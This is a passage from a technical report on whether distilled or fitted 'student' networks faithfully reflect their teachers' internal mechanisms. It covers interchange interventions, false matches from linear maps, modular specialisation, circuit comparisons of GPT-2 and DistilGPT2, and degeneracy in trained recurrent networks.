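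Researchers usually restrict the map to linear functions, and often to rotations, and the Pythia experiments give some support for this. The largest model began to solve the task with names after about 3,000 training steps. The eight-layer map scored almost perfectly both before and after that point, while the linear map's score rose as the model learned. Sutter and colleagues say this intuitively favours linear maps, but that they can't justify the intuition formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task too.

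A linear map can miss a real match if the teacher encodes a variable nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks stored each symbol as a direction in the hidden state and its position in the sequence as a magnitude. The same symbol at several positions could therefore lie on a single line, and a linear map can't separate those positions. The example is awkward for distillation because the structured student is often a small recurrent network.

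Linear maps can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens when one direction in the hidden state distinguishes the inputs, another controls the output, and the map joins the two even though they aren't connected in the model.

Suppose a model's hidden state is (g, n). The number g is −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman", but nothing later in the model uses it. The number n controls the verb, which is plural if n is above zero. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for both. Now take the linear map u = g + n, v = g:

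| Sentence | g | n | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, "the man" | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Source, "the woman" | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Base with u from the source | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The swap changes n to 1, and the model then produces a plural verb. The result appears to show that the model makes verbs plural after feminine subjects, although it never uses gender.

A 45-degree rotation would move n only to 0, the boundary between singular and plural. The linear map succeeds because it also stretches the space. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that can't stretch, which would rule out this map. But if g were −2 and +2, the rotation would raise n to 1 and the false match would return. Sutter and colleagues prove that linear maps can always produce false matches when the inputs are well enough separated along the unused direction,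 and prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

They found the false gender rule in a real model, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. They then varied the hidden state along those two coordinates and recorded which verb the model made more probable at each point. Masculine and feminine sentences separated along one diagonal, while the more probable verb changed along the other. For real agreement between a verb and a singular or plural subject, each sentence already lay in the region that produced its own verb.

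The same pattern appeared with a rule that, unlike the gender rule, is a plausible explanation. In two-digit addition, a model might compute whether the ones digits add up to more than 9 and, if so, carry a 1. If the base is 27 + 64 = 91, which has a carry, and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, which doesn't, replacing the base's carry with the source's should give 81. Rotations had failed to reveal a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B. The slightly more flexible map revealed one that passed the test, but the model's states again separated along one diagonal while the answer changed along the other. The map could also link the same carry signal to changes in the answer other than 10, which no carry should cause.

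### Testing the map on new inputs

A map that has merely memorised the right answers should fail on inputs it hasn't seen. In the Pythia experiments, the nonlinear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but accuracy was low on sentences with names that had not appeared in training. Geiger and colleagues also cite a study in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task, such as a question about prices in a different currency.

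The drawback is that someone has to decide which new inputs count. The false gender rule and the false carry both passed on held-out examples of the same kind as the training examples, so an ordinary test set isn't enough. But if the new inputs are too different, the teacher may use another mechanism for them, and a student that correctly modeled the teacher on the original task would fail.

Swaps raise a related concern because they can put a network into states that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give the example of states that fill a disc of radius r around the origin. If the source state is (r, 0) and the base state is (0, r), replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the origin and so outside the disc. They also tested three common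 kinds of intervention on language models, including distributed alignment search, and all three produced states unlike the natural ones.

The unnatural part of a state is harmless if later layers ignore it. But it can activate a pathway that the network does not normally use, and the output may then match the prediction for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues add a penalty that keeps swapped states close to natural states with the desired values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this brought the swapped states closer to natural ones without lowering interchange-intervention accuracy. In synthetic tasks, a version of the penalty also improved accuracy on new kinds of input. The penalty requires natural examples of the desired values, which may not exist for rare combinations. It may also miss a false match like the gender rule, because the swapped state can be natural for some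 other sentence, such as one with a plural subject.

Ablation is another check, since removing a variable that a model uses should hurt its performance. Llama 3.1 answered 99.1% of the two-digit sums correctly. When Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions that supposedly held the carry, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, and removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. The model hardly needed those two dimensions to add, even though swapping values in them could change the answer by 10. The researchers call this strong evidence rather than proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component.

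## The view that the student must keep the teacher's division of labour

People usually understand a complicated system by learning what each part does and how the parts fit together. A neurologist who knows that one brain area processes vision and another controls movement can predict that damage to the first will impair sight but leave movement intact. A student model of that brain that did both jobs in a single part would wrongly predict that the damage would impair both.

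Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, list the properties theorists have expected of a module: it does one part of a larger job, responds to a particular kind of input, has limited access to information elsewhere in the system, and can fail without disrupting the other modules. A person can then study the modules one at a time and trace a failure to its source.

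The modular view is stricter than the causal view. The student with variables S and D passes the causal test if the map can be a rotation, even though each variable blends both of the teacher's units. Modular fidelity excludes such blends because a person cannot learn from either variable what one part of the teacher does.

There is also a good case for merging. The two-state parity machine merges the states of the four-state one and is a better summary of what both compute. A teacher may also divide its work for reasons unrelated to the task. A twelve-layer transformer might use two layers for a step that one could do alone, and a student that does it in one layer is easier to read. The drawback appears only when somebody damages or edits one of the teacher's two layers, because the student has no part that corresponds to that layer alone. A constructive abstraction already permits such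 merging. Splitting is riskier because if one part of the teacher does two jobs and the student gives each job its own part, the student's structure wrongly implies that either job could fail alone.

### Modules of wiring and modules of function

One way to identify a system's modules from its wiring is to look for groups of neurons with many connections inside the group and few to the outside. Béna and Goodman tested whether such groups also do separate jobs. They built networks from two groups of 25 recurrent neurons and showed each group a different handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether exactly one of them was odd. The task divides neatly between the groups, because each can recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit, odd or even.

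They varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the groups that the network actually had. The standard measure of modular wiring, Q, compares the connections inside groups with the number expected if the wiring were random. For these networks it is

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Q is 0 when every neuron connects to every other, and it approaches its maximum of 0.5 as the connections between the groups disappear. When a tenth of those connections remain, Q is 0.41.

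Function is harder to measure, so they used three methods:

- Probing: they froze the trained network and trained a separate one to recognise each digit from the activity of one group.
- Ablation: they trained a readout on both groups, masked one group, and measured how much worse the readout became at each digit.
- Correlation: they held one digit fixed, varied the other, and measured how similar the group's activity stayed.

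Each method gives a number M(m, k) for the link between group m and digit k. They rescaled it so that the baseline b, which for probing is the accuracy of guessing, becomes 0, and then took differences:

M̄(m, k) = (M(m, k) − b) / (1 − b)

Fₘ = M̄(m, 0) − M̄(m, 1)

F = |F₀ − F₁| / 2

Suppose a probe on the first group recognises that group's own digit 91% of the time and the other group's digit 55% of the time. With ten digits, b is 0.1, so the rescaled values are 0.9 and 0.5, and F₀ is 0.4. If the second group is the mirror image, F₁ is −0.4 and the network's specialisation F is 0.4. F is zero if the probes on both groups recognise both digits equally well.

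Even networks with Q above 0.4 were only weakly specialised, and all three measures rose sharply only when Q was near its maximum value. In an earlier version of the work with 100 neurons in each group, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) found that two of their three measures began to rise only when Q passed 0.49, where fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the groups were present. The groups needed to exchange only one bit, but they exchanged much more when they had more connections.

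Specialisation was also stronger when the groups had few neurons or few connections between them, and it disappeared when the two digits were highly correlated, because knowing one digit then reveals most of the other. When both groups saw both digits, they specialised only if each was too small to recognise both. Within a single run, specialisation dropped as soon as the groups began to communicate over many connections. If one digit appeared before the other, the group whose own digit had not yet appeared started to specialise in the one already visible. A student could therefore match its teacher's division of labour at one moment but not at another.

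The measures also depend on the researcher's idea of what the jobs are. In networks with separate outputs, one group often made all the decisions while the other supplied context. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that this is arguably a form of specialisation, but all three measures test for a division by digit and so don't detect it.

This is a warning for anyone who builds modules into a student's architecture, as Park and colleagues propose to do with parts that resemble brain areas. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* makes the same point about ordinary deep networks and proposes making groups of neurons compete for inputs during training. In *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, recurrent networks had to hold two independent memories, and their neurons mixed the two unless training penalised shared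 information between groups. With that penalty, the groups specialised first in function and later in wiring.

A network's wiring can determine what each part computes if it leaves no alternative. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes a network with two blocks that each receive one input. Their outputs are combined only in a later layer. The target functions had the form χ[ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂)]. A Gaussian bump fits this form if ψ₁ and ψ₂ are quadratic, and the trained blocks did compute quadratic functions of their inputs.

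### What DistilGPT2 kept, merged and dropped

Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared the parts of a teacher, GPT-2, with those of its student, DistilGPT2. GPT-2 is a language model with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, and DistilGPT2 has 6 layers and 82 million. In both models, each layer has 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes each word position separately. The main task was to continue a sequence of numbers scattered through filler text, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2."

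They measured performance by the logit difference, the log of the ratio of the correct next number's probability to that of the last number given. GPT-2 scored 6.11, which makes the correct number about 450 times as likely, and DistilGPT2 scored 3.75, or about 43 times. To find each model's circuit, they ablated one component at a time, replacing its activity with its average on corrupted prompts, and kept the components whose ablation lowered the logit difference by at least 20%. Each circuit retained about 80% of its model's logit difference when they ablated everything else. When they ablated the circuit instead, both models gave the last number a slightly higher probability than the correct one.

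They then worked out what the main heads did and paired those with the same role. The table gives the change in logit difference when they ablated each head.

| Role of the head | GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detects repeated items | −27.83% | No counterpart |
| Detects the numbers | −33.18% | −87.73% |
| Moves the numbers to the last position | −41.64% | −72.83% |
| Finds the next number | −34.94% | −77.57% |

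Without its number-detecting head, GPT-2 would still favour the correct answer by about 59 to 1, but DistilGPT2 would favour it by only about 1.6 to 1. One reason is probably that GPT-2 has a backup head. When Haskins and Adams restored clean activity to one head at a time, two heads in the same layer of GPT-2 recovered the number information, but only one head in DistilGPT2 did. The student is a fair summary of what this part of the teacher does, but a poor predictor of what happens when that part fails.

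The repeated-item head had no counterpart in the student. Its name comes from earlier research, but probes suggested that it mainly encodes the previous number, so it is unclear exactly what the student lost.

The student also merged parts. In GPT-2, the correct answer emerges around the MLPs of layers 9 and 10, and in DistilGPT2 around the MLP of layer 4. The student's MLP resembled both of the teacher's, with cosine similarities of 0.63 and 0.69 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Haskins and Adams conclude that it performs the functions of both. The evidence for this merger is weaker than the evidence for the heads' roles, because the similarities are moderate and the detailed patching tests Haskins and Adams report are for heads.

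Two other changes made the student tidier than its teacher. GPT-2's layer-8 MLP wrongly pushes the answer towards the last number given, and DistilGPT2 has no close equivalent. The head that finds the next number also promotes the last number given far less often in the student. Haskins and Adams checked which words each head's output promotes most. In GPT-2, the correct next number was among the top five in 87% of examples, and the last number given was among them in 59%. In DistilGPT2, the figures were 97% and 4%. Someone who learned about GPT-2 from its student would understand this head's main role but would not know that it also promotes the last number given.

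They found a similar pattern in BERT, which reads text in both directions, and its student DistilBERT. The student again had no repeated-item head. Ablating the number-detecting head reduced the teacher's logit difference by 6.57% and eliminated the student's. One pair of MLPs mattered more to the teacher, where ablation reduced the logit difference by 76.68%, compared with only 4.98% in the student. The activity of these two MLPs was very similar, with a cosine of 0.93, so parts with similar activity can differ greatly in how much they affect the output.

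The third pair was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Minitron, its 4-billion-parameter student. Haskins and Adams didn't map full circuits in models this large, but they ablated each component. Ablation lowered performance by more than 20% for two components in the teacher and eight in the student. The student did slightly better than its teacher on the number task, so its greater fragility wasn't a sign of general weakness. On short factual questions, 1.89% of the student's components caused a drop of more than 10% when ablated, compared with 0.66% of the teacher's.

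| Pair | Mean drop per component, teacher | Mean drop per component, student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 | 3.06% | 12.24% |
| BERT and DistilBERT | 6.26% | 16.89% |
| Llama and Minitron | 0.84% | 2.20% |

Some of this difference arises because each student has half as many layers as its teacher. The same total dependence spread over half as many components would double the mean. The means rose by factors of 4.0, 2.7 and 2.6, so the smaller number of components can't explain the whole increase. But Haskins and Adams didn't compare the students with a small network trained without a teacher, so the dependence on a few parts may come from the students' size rather than from distillation.

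### A score for matching parts

Mapping circuits by hand takes too long for large models, so Haskins and Adams propose an alignment score that a program can compute. The score combines how similar two parts are with how much each one matters.

The influence I(c) of a component c is the fall in the logit difference when they ablate it, divided by the largest such fall in the same model. If ablation improves performance, I(c) is 0. The similarity S of two heads is the cosine between their average activities over the dataset. For MLPs it is the average cosine, ignoring sign, between the three main directions in which their activity varies. The method pairs each teacher component with the most similar student component of the same type. With N teacher components, the score is

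A = (1/N) Σ S · (1 − |I_T − I_S|)

where I_T and I_S are the influences of the two components in a pair.

For example, a teacher might have two components. The first has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and matches it in influence, so it contributes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The second has a similarity of 0.6 and an influence that differs from its partner's by 0.5, so it contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The average is 0.6.

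The formula has weaknesses as a measure of modular fidelity. Several teacher components can share one partner, so if two teacher MLPs each have an influence of 0.5 and the student merges them into one MLP that also has an influence of 0.5, the score records no loss. A teacher component that the student dropped is still matched to the nearest available partner, and student components that aren't matched to any teacher component don't count.

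Second, the score weights every teacher component equally, however little it matters. GPT-2 has 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Suppose 150 of these 156 components have no influence on a task, and each has a similarity of 0.95 to a matched student component that also has no influence. Even if the other six components add nothing to the score, it is still 0.91.

The results suggest this weakness matters in practice. In the table, a negative logit difference means the model gives the wrong answer a higher logit than the right one. The name task is to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something.

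| Task | Models | First model's logit difference | Second model's logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Llama, Minitron | 4.18 | 4.87 | 0.978 |
| Numbers | GPT-2, DistilGPT2 | 6.12 | 3.92 | 0.945 |
| Number words | GPT-2, DistilGPT2 | 3.85 | −1.68 | 0.940 |
| Names | GPT-2, DistilGPT2 | 3.16 | −0.54 | 0.918 |
| Numbers | BERT, DistilBERT | 0.71 | −0.17 | 0.887 |
| Numbers | GPT-2, DistilBERT | 6.12 | −0.17 | 0.765 |

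DistilGPT2 fails at number words and at names, yet it scores above 0.9 on both. In the name task, its heads show the same attention patterns as the teacher's, but two of the important ones attend much more weakly. A student can therefore have parts that resemble the teacher's but don't perform their function.

Haskins and Adams instead emphasise that, on the numbers task, the BERT pair's logit differences are closer together than the GPT-2 pair's (0.88 apart, compared with 2.20), but the BERT pair has the lower alignment score. They conclude that similar performance is not a reliable sign of similar computation. The conclusion is reasonable, but this comparison gives it little support, because BERT could barely do the task and had little performance to lose. DistilGPT2 lost 36% of its teacher's logit difference, while DistilBERT lost all of it and came to prefer the wrong answer. Relative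 to the teacher's performance, the BERT pair therefore had the larger gap as well as the lower alignment score.

### The baseline the score needs

GPT-2 and DistilBERT score 0.77, although they are not teacher and student and learned from different data with different objectives. That is high when we have no reason to expect them to use the same units for the same things, and it suggests that much of the score comes from something other than shared computation. When Haskins and Adams added increasing noise to DistilGPT2's activity, the score levelled off near 0.2 rather than 0, which they attribute to leftover structure or to regularities in the words themselves.

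A more informative scale would start at the score of a suitable control, A₀:

A′ = (A − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

If A₀ is 0.765, the GPT-2 pair's score of 0.945 becomes an A′ of 0.77. But DistilBERT differs from DistilGPT2 in architecture as well as training, so it's an easy control to beat. A harder control would be a network with DistilGPT2's architecture, trained on the same text without a teacher, like the ordinary networks that Mason-Williams and colleagues used as controls for agreement in outputs. If that network scored 0.93, A′ would be only 0.22.

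Minitron's makers removed half of Llama's layers and trained the rest to match Llama's outputs. Minitron may have the highest score because it inherited its parts from Llama, in which case distillation could have raised the score, lowered it or left it unchanged. The obvious control is to score the pruned model before distillation. Comparing two copies of the teacher trained from different random starting weights would also show how high a score to expect from networks that differ only by chance.

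The controls would have to use the same settings as the main comparison, because the score depends on them. The GPT-2 pair scored 0.945 with 384 examples but 0.865 with 100, and with 100 examples its score ranged from 0.81 to 0.95 across nine versions of the formula. The three teacher-student pairs kept the same order in every version, which supports using the score to rank students, but a value such as 0.9 has no fixed meaning.

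### When a student must recover the teacher's modules

Under some conditions, a student that matches its teacher's outputs is certain to find its modules. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, studied a teacher that performs many tasks by combining M modules. Each module is a table of weights Θ⁽ᵐ⁾, and each task has a list of numbers z that sets how much of each module to use:

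W = Σₘ z⁽ᵐ⁾ Θ⁽ᵐ⁾

output = aᵀψ(Wx)

Here x is the input, ψ is the activation function and a holds the output weights, which are the same for every task. The student has the same form. Its training data include inputs and outputs from each task but not z, so it has to learn its own mixing numbers.

Suppose the student matches the teacher perfectly on the training tasks. Schug and colleagues prove that it will also match on every other combination of modules if three main conditions hold:

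- Every module appears in at least one training task.
- The training tasks connect the modules, so that a chain of tasks, each sharing a module with the next, links any two of them.
- The student has the same number of modules and hidden units as the teacher.

The proof also assumes that the inputs cover the whole input space, that there are at least as many inputs as modules, and that the weights avoid certain special cases. The number of training tasks needed grows only in proportion to the number of modules, although the number of possible combinations grows exponentially.

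The second condition is the least obvious. Suppose a teacher has six modules and the training tasks combine modules 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6. These tasks cover every module, but the student will probably fail on a task that combines 1 and 6. Adding tasks that combine 3 and 4 solves the problem.

A smaller case, in which the teacher has two modules and two hidden neurons, shows why. A, B, C and D are lists of input weights, and the student learns from tasks that use one module at a time.

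| Task | Teacher's neurons | Student's neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Module 1 only | A and C | A and C |
| Module 2 only | B and D | D and B |
| Both modules | A + B and C + D | A + D and C + B |

The order of the neurons doesn't affect the output, so the student is perfect on the first two tasks. But it learned the second module with its neurons in the other order, so when a task needs both modules, it adds the wrong weights together. A training task that used both would have forced it to use a consistent order.

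Extra hidden units cause a different failure. Schug and colleagues construct a student with three neurons for a teacher with one. The student is correct on every task that combines modules 1 and 2 or modules 2 and 3, because in each case one of its neurons cancels another. On a task that combines all three modules, the neurons no longer cancel this way, and the student's output is wrong.

In experiments with known teacher modules, students recovered the modules well when the tasks were connected and less well otherwise. A few extra units helped training, but with more than about eight times the teacher's hidden units and twice its modules, recovery got worse on tasks where each module was either on or off. In a harder version with limited data for each task, modular students did well on new combinations, while two standard methods without modules failed.

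The theorem guarantees that the student recovers the teacher's modules only up to a linear transformation. Each student module can therefore blend several teacher modules, so a researcher cannot necessarily read the teacher's division of labour off the student. For example, a student with modules Θ⁽¹⁾ + Θ⁽²⁾ and Θ⁽¹⁾ − Θ⁽²⁾ satisfies the theorem, just as S and D can stand in for x₁ and x₂. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, which concerns reasoning in language models, gives conditions for a stronger result, in which training recovers the modules up to a relabelling of each one.

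The third condition also excludes students smaller than their teachers, which most structured students are. The theorem assumes unlimited data, and Schug and colleagues can't guarantee that ordinary training will find the modular solution even when it is the best one. The conditions still help in choosing which tasks to include, but only if the researcher has some idea of what the teacher's modules are. With a brain or a language model, that is often what the researcher hopes to learn.

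### How the range of the data shapes the student

The data can also determine whether a student's neurons specialise at all. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) examines when a network will give two signals separate neurons rather than mixing them. The networks have two constraints borrowed from biology: activity can't be negative, and training penalises high activity and large weights.

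Take two uncorrelated signals s₁ and s₂ that each range from −1 to 1 and average zero. A neuron that carries only one of them needs a constant of 1 added to keep its activity from going below zero. A mixed neuron carries s₁ + s₂ plus a constant b. The varying parts use the same energy either way, so only the squares of the constants need comparing. These add up to 1² + 1² = 2 for two separate neurons and b² for the mixed neuron.

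If both signals can be −1 at the same time, b has to be 2 and the mixed neuron's penalty is 4, which is higher than the penalty for separate neurons. But if the sum of the signals never falls below −1.2, b can be 1.2. This reduces the mixed neuron's penalty to 1.44, which is lower than the penalty for separate neurons.

Whether separate or mixed neurons are best therefore depends on whether the signals can reach their extremes together, that is, whether the data reach the corners of a plot of s₁ against s₂. Dorrell and colleagues prove an exact condition, which also takes correlations into account, for linear networks that reproduce their inputs. They give an example where removing one data point changes the best solution from separate neurons to mixed ones.

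They then tested the idea on distillation. Both teachers and students were recurrent networks. The teachers had random weights and tanh units, and the students had ReLU units and the two biological constraints. They chose the teacher's inputs to control which combinations of hidden activity occurred. The students' neurons became mixed when they removed the corners from the teacher's joint activity, and mixed more slowly when they only made the corner combinations rarer. The students stayed modular when they made the teacher's units statistically dependent but kept the corners.

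The division of labour in a student of this kind thus depends partly on the inputs the researcher happened to use. If two researchers distilled the same teacher, one with recordings that include the corners and one without, the first could get a modular student and the second a mixed one. Neither result would show how the teacher divides its work.

The choice of variables to measure can also mislead. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron encoded one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would find neurons that seemed to respond to both but actually encoded the third. Someone comparing teacher and student could mistakenly find a difference in modularity for the same reason.

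Adding the missing combinations may be enough to separate the neurons again. In a simulation of animals looking for rewards, networks kept location and reward in separate neurons as long as some rooms had randomly placed rewards, and mixed them only when every room had rewards in the same fixed places. But the added combinations can't be too rare. The theory assumes that the network reproduces its signals perfectly, and when Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, the best solution ignored points with very low probability.

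## How different two models can be inside when their outputs agree

A system is degenerate when many internally different versions of it behave the same way. The uniqueness theorems for neural networks rule this out only if a researcher knows the exact output for every input and compares networks of the same form. Neither condition holds in practice, so researchers have measured how much models that behave alike can differ internally. They train many small recurrent networks on one task, or fit student models to teacher models they built themselves, so that they know how the teachers work.

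### A chain mistaken for an attractor

A circuit that keeps a running total of its inputs needs a memory that lasts longer than the activity of a single neuron. Neuroscientists have two well-known linear models of such a circuit. In a line attractor, one pattern of activity excites itself just enough to cancel its own decay. In a feedforward chain, each stage passes a delayed and smoothed copy of its activity to the next, so the memory lasts as long as the signal takes to travel down the chain. Because no pattern in the chain sustains itself, every time constant is that of a single neuron, however long the chain is. The stages can also be patterns spread over all the neurons, in which case a recording of individual neurons doesn't look like a chain.

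In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) built one network of each type, with 500 neurons each, and gave both the same signal to add up. They then recorded 25 neurons (5%) from each network and fitted a linear system with five internal variables to each set of recordings. The fitting procedure also received the true input signal. Both fitted systems reproduced the recordings very well.

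The student of the line attractor correctly had one very slow direction, although its time constant was too short. The student of the chain also had one, even though its teacher had none. Neuroscientists sometimes score such models by log₂(τ₁/τ₂), where τ₁ and τ₂ are the two longest time constants, and take a score above 1 as a sign of a line attractor. Both students scored above 6, meaning that the longest time constant was more than 64 times the next, whereas the chain itself would score 0.

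The score comes from a 2023 study by Nair and colleagues that reported an approximate line attractor for aggression in the hypothalamus. The simulation shows that a chain could also have produced a good fit and a high score, but not that they were wrong.

### Two neurons, one of them hidden

To explain the error, Qian and colleagues worked out what a student learns from a linear teacher driven by random noise. The teacher's connections are a matrix B. The student is a network of the same type with one unit for each recorded neuron and the same time constant for each unit. After a very long recording, the student's connections are

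A = P B S Pᵀ (P S Pᵀ + ρI)⁻¹

Here P selects the recorded neurons, S holds the variances and covariances of all the teacher's neurons, and ρ is a small penalty on large weights. If the researcher records every neuron and ρ is zero, P drops out, S cancels, and A equals B, so the student is exactly right.

The smallest case that goes wrong has two neurons. Neuron 2 drives neuron 1 with weight w, and the researcher records only neuron 1:

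dz₁/dt = −z₁ + w·z₂ + noise

dz₂/dt = −z₂ + noise

Neither neuron excites itself, so both have a time constant of 1. To find S, we add up the effects of past noise. A unit of noise that hit neuron 1 a time t ago still contributes e⁻ᵗ to neuron 1, and one that hit neuron 2 contributes w·t·e⁻ᵗ to neuron 1 and e⁻ᵗ to neuron 2. With the noise scaled so that a neuron on its own has a variance of 1,

S₁₁ = 2∫(1 + w²t²)e⁻²ᵗ dt = 1 + w²/2

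S₁₂ = 2∫ w·t·e⁻²ᵗ dt = w/2

where the integrals run from zero to infinity. The student has a single weight a, from its one unit to itself. With ρ at zero, the formula gives

a = w·S₁₂/S₁₁ = w²/(2 + w²)

and the student's time constant is 1/(1 − a) = 1 + w²/2. If w is 4, the student's time constant is 9, although every time constant in the teacher is 1.

The variance of neuron 1 is also 9 when w is 4, and most of that variation comes from neuron 2. The student has no neuron 2 and receives only as much noise as a single neuron would, so it can vary this much only if the effect of that noise decays more slowly. In this example, a researcher could still detect the mistake by comparing activity across longer time lags. The correlation between neuron 1's activity at one moment and three time units later is 0.18 in the teacher and 0.72 in the student.

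Longer chains make the error worse. If every connection in the chain has a weight of 1 and the researcher records only the last neuron, the same formula gives a time constant of 1.5 for a chain of two neurons, 11.3 for 100 and 25.2 for 500. Qian and colleagues also analysed a student fitted to a fixed number of neurons at the end of a very long chain. It reproduces the connections among those neurons correctly, but it gives the first of them, which receives the signal from the unrecorded part of the chain, a connection to itself with a weight close to 1. This connection makes the neuron's activity decay very slowly, and the student uses that slow decay in place of all the unrecorded neurons.

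### When missing neurons mislead

Missing neurons do less harm when connections are symmetric, meaning that any two neurons influence each other equally. The two-unit system from the start of this report is symmetric, with time constants of 5 and 0.56 seconds. If noise drives it and a researcher records only x₁, the student's time constant is 2.8 seconds, which matches neither of the teacher's but lies between them. Qian and colleagues prove that when ρ is zero, the student's time constants always stay within the teacher's range for symmetric teachers and a somewhat larger class. They also prove that a student will recover a nearly perfect symmetric line attractor from a small fraction of its neurons if the attractor's activity is spread over the whole network.

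A student without a slow direction is therefore fair evidence against a line attractor of this kind, but a student with one is weak evidence for it.

Low-rank teachers caused similar errors. Qian and colleagues built teachers of rank two and three in which activity in every direction decays at least as fast as a single neuron's. Students fitted to 5% of the neurons still developed a line attractor when the teacher had rank two and a plane of nearly constant states when it had rank three. With tanh units, students also developed stable fixed points and steady oscillations that their teachers lacked. Four fitting methods produced such mismatches, and giving the student 200 extra units to represent the unrecorded neurons didn't fix the problem.

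Someone who distils an artificial network can record every unit, so no neurons need be missing. But a structured student is usually much smaller than its teacher, and a small network whose units have short time constants can't contain a long chain, so it can produce a long memory only through slow decay. Choosing the smallest model that explains enough of the variation, as is common, adds to the bias toward slow decay. For the two integrating networks, Qian and colleagues calculate that this practice would select a student with at most two variables.

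They also report that delay embedding, the first step of Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), didn't appear to distinguish the chain from the line attractor. A small DSA distance might therefore not rule out this error either.

### How much trained networks vary

Networks also differ internally when nothing is hidden from them. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained 3,400 RNNs on four tasks: storing bits, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, producing a sine wave of a requested frequency, and tracking a position from speed and direction. In the basic set-up, they trained 50 networks on each task, each with 128 tanh units and different random starting weights, until the training error was close to its minimum.

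Huang and colleagues measured the variation within each group at three levels:

- Behaviour: they doubled the length of the trials, or of the delay in the comparison task, and took the standard deviation of the networks' errors.
- Dynamics: they computed the DSA distance between every two networks and took the average.
- Weights: they reordered one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible and measured the remaining difference between the weight matrices.

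In symbols, the weight distance is

d(W₁, W₂) = min over P of ‖W₁ − PᵀW₂P‖

where P ranges over all reorderings of the units. They then changed one factor at a time:

| Change | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights | Variation in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Stronger feature learning | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| More units | Falls | Falls | Falls |
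| Penalty that favours low rank or few connections | Falls | Falls | Falls |

They made tasks harder by adding more channels, lengthening the delay, or asking for the size of the difference between two pulses as well as its sign. The fall in the first column supports what Cao and Yamins called the contravariance principle, the idea that fewer mechanisms can solve a harder task. Feature learning is the degree to which training reshapes a network's internal features rather than using the random ones it started with. A network that relies on its random features keeps more of its own starting point, which would explain why its dynamics differ more from those of other networks.

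The rise in weight variation is less worrying than it looks. Harder tasks push the weights further from their starting values, and the distance between two networks' weight matrices grows with the size of the weights. The measure also counts tanh networks as different when they differ only by sign flips that leave their behaviour unchanged. Two units coupled by weights of 0.8 can be equivalent to two coupled by −0.8, yet the distance between their weight matrices is 2.26.

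The second row is more troubling because the dynamics became more alike while behaviour on longer trials became less alike. Huang and colleagues suspect overfitting to the training trials. Whatever the cause, students with similar dynamics on familiar inputs may still behave differently on unfamiliar ones.

The first row is encouraging for distillation because matching a teacher's internal activity as well as its outputs is harder than matching the outputs alone, so it should leave less room for different dynamics. However, Huang and colleagues didn't test students of a teacher. The third row is discouraging because structured students are small. Its result also depends on a special scaling of the weights and learning rate that keeps feature learning constant as networks grow. Under ordinary scaling, larger networks learn features less, and their dynamics can vary more. The last row favours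 low-rank and sparse students, though the main evidence for it comes from the comparison task. Less variation also means only that the networks agree with one another, and the students of the chain show that a preference for simple dynamics can make them agree on the wrong answer.

### Fixed points that most networks share

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues found more agreement in an earlier study, *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019). They trained 2,880 networks for each of three tasks, covering every combination of four architectures (a plain RNN and three with gates that control how fast the state changes), two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty, with 30 random starts for each combination.

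Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the networks' geometry with SVCCA, which finds the linear combinations of two networks' activity that correlate best. They also compared the arrangement of fixed points. In the three-bit memory task, a typical network had eight stable fixed points, like the teacher that Versteeg and colleagues used, with unstable points between them. They started each network's state close to each fixed point, let it run, and noted where it ended up. They repeated this 100 times for each point to estimate the probabilities of moving from any fixed point to any other, then compared the resulting tables between networks.

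The geometry of the networks' activity differed systematically between architectures and between activation functions in all three tasks. In the memory task, every type of network had much the same table of transitions between fixed points. In the second task, producing sine waves, every type had one fixed point for each requested frequency, with activity oscillating around it. The third task was to add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other. Every type used an approximate line attractor for this, but the arrangement of fixed points varied with the activation function. The plain RNNs also added the signal along a single slow direction, while the gated networks used many. A plain RNN distilled from a gated network could well have one slow direction where its teacher had many.

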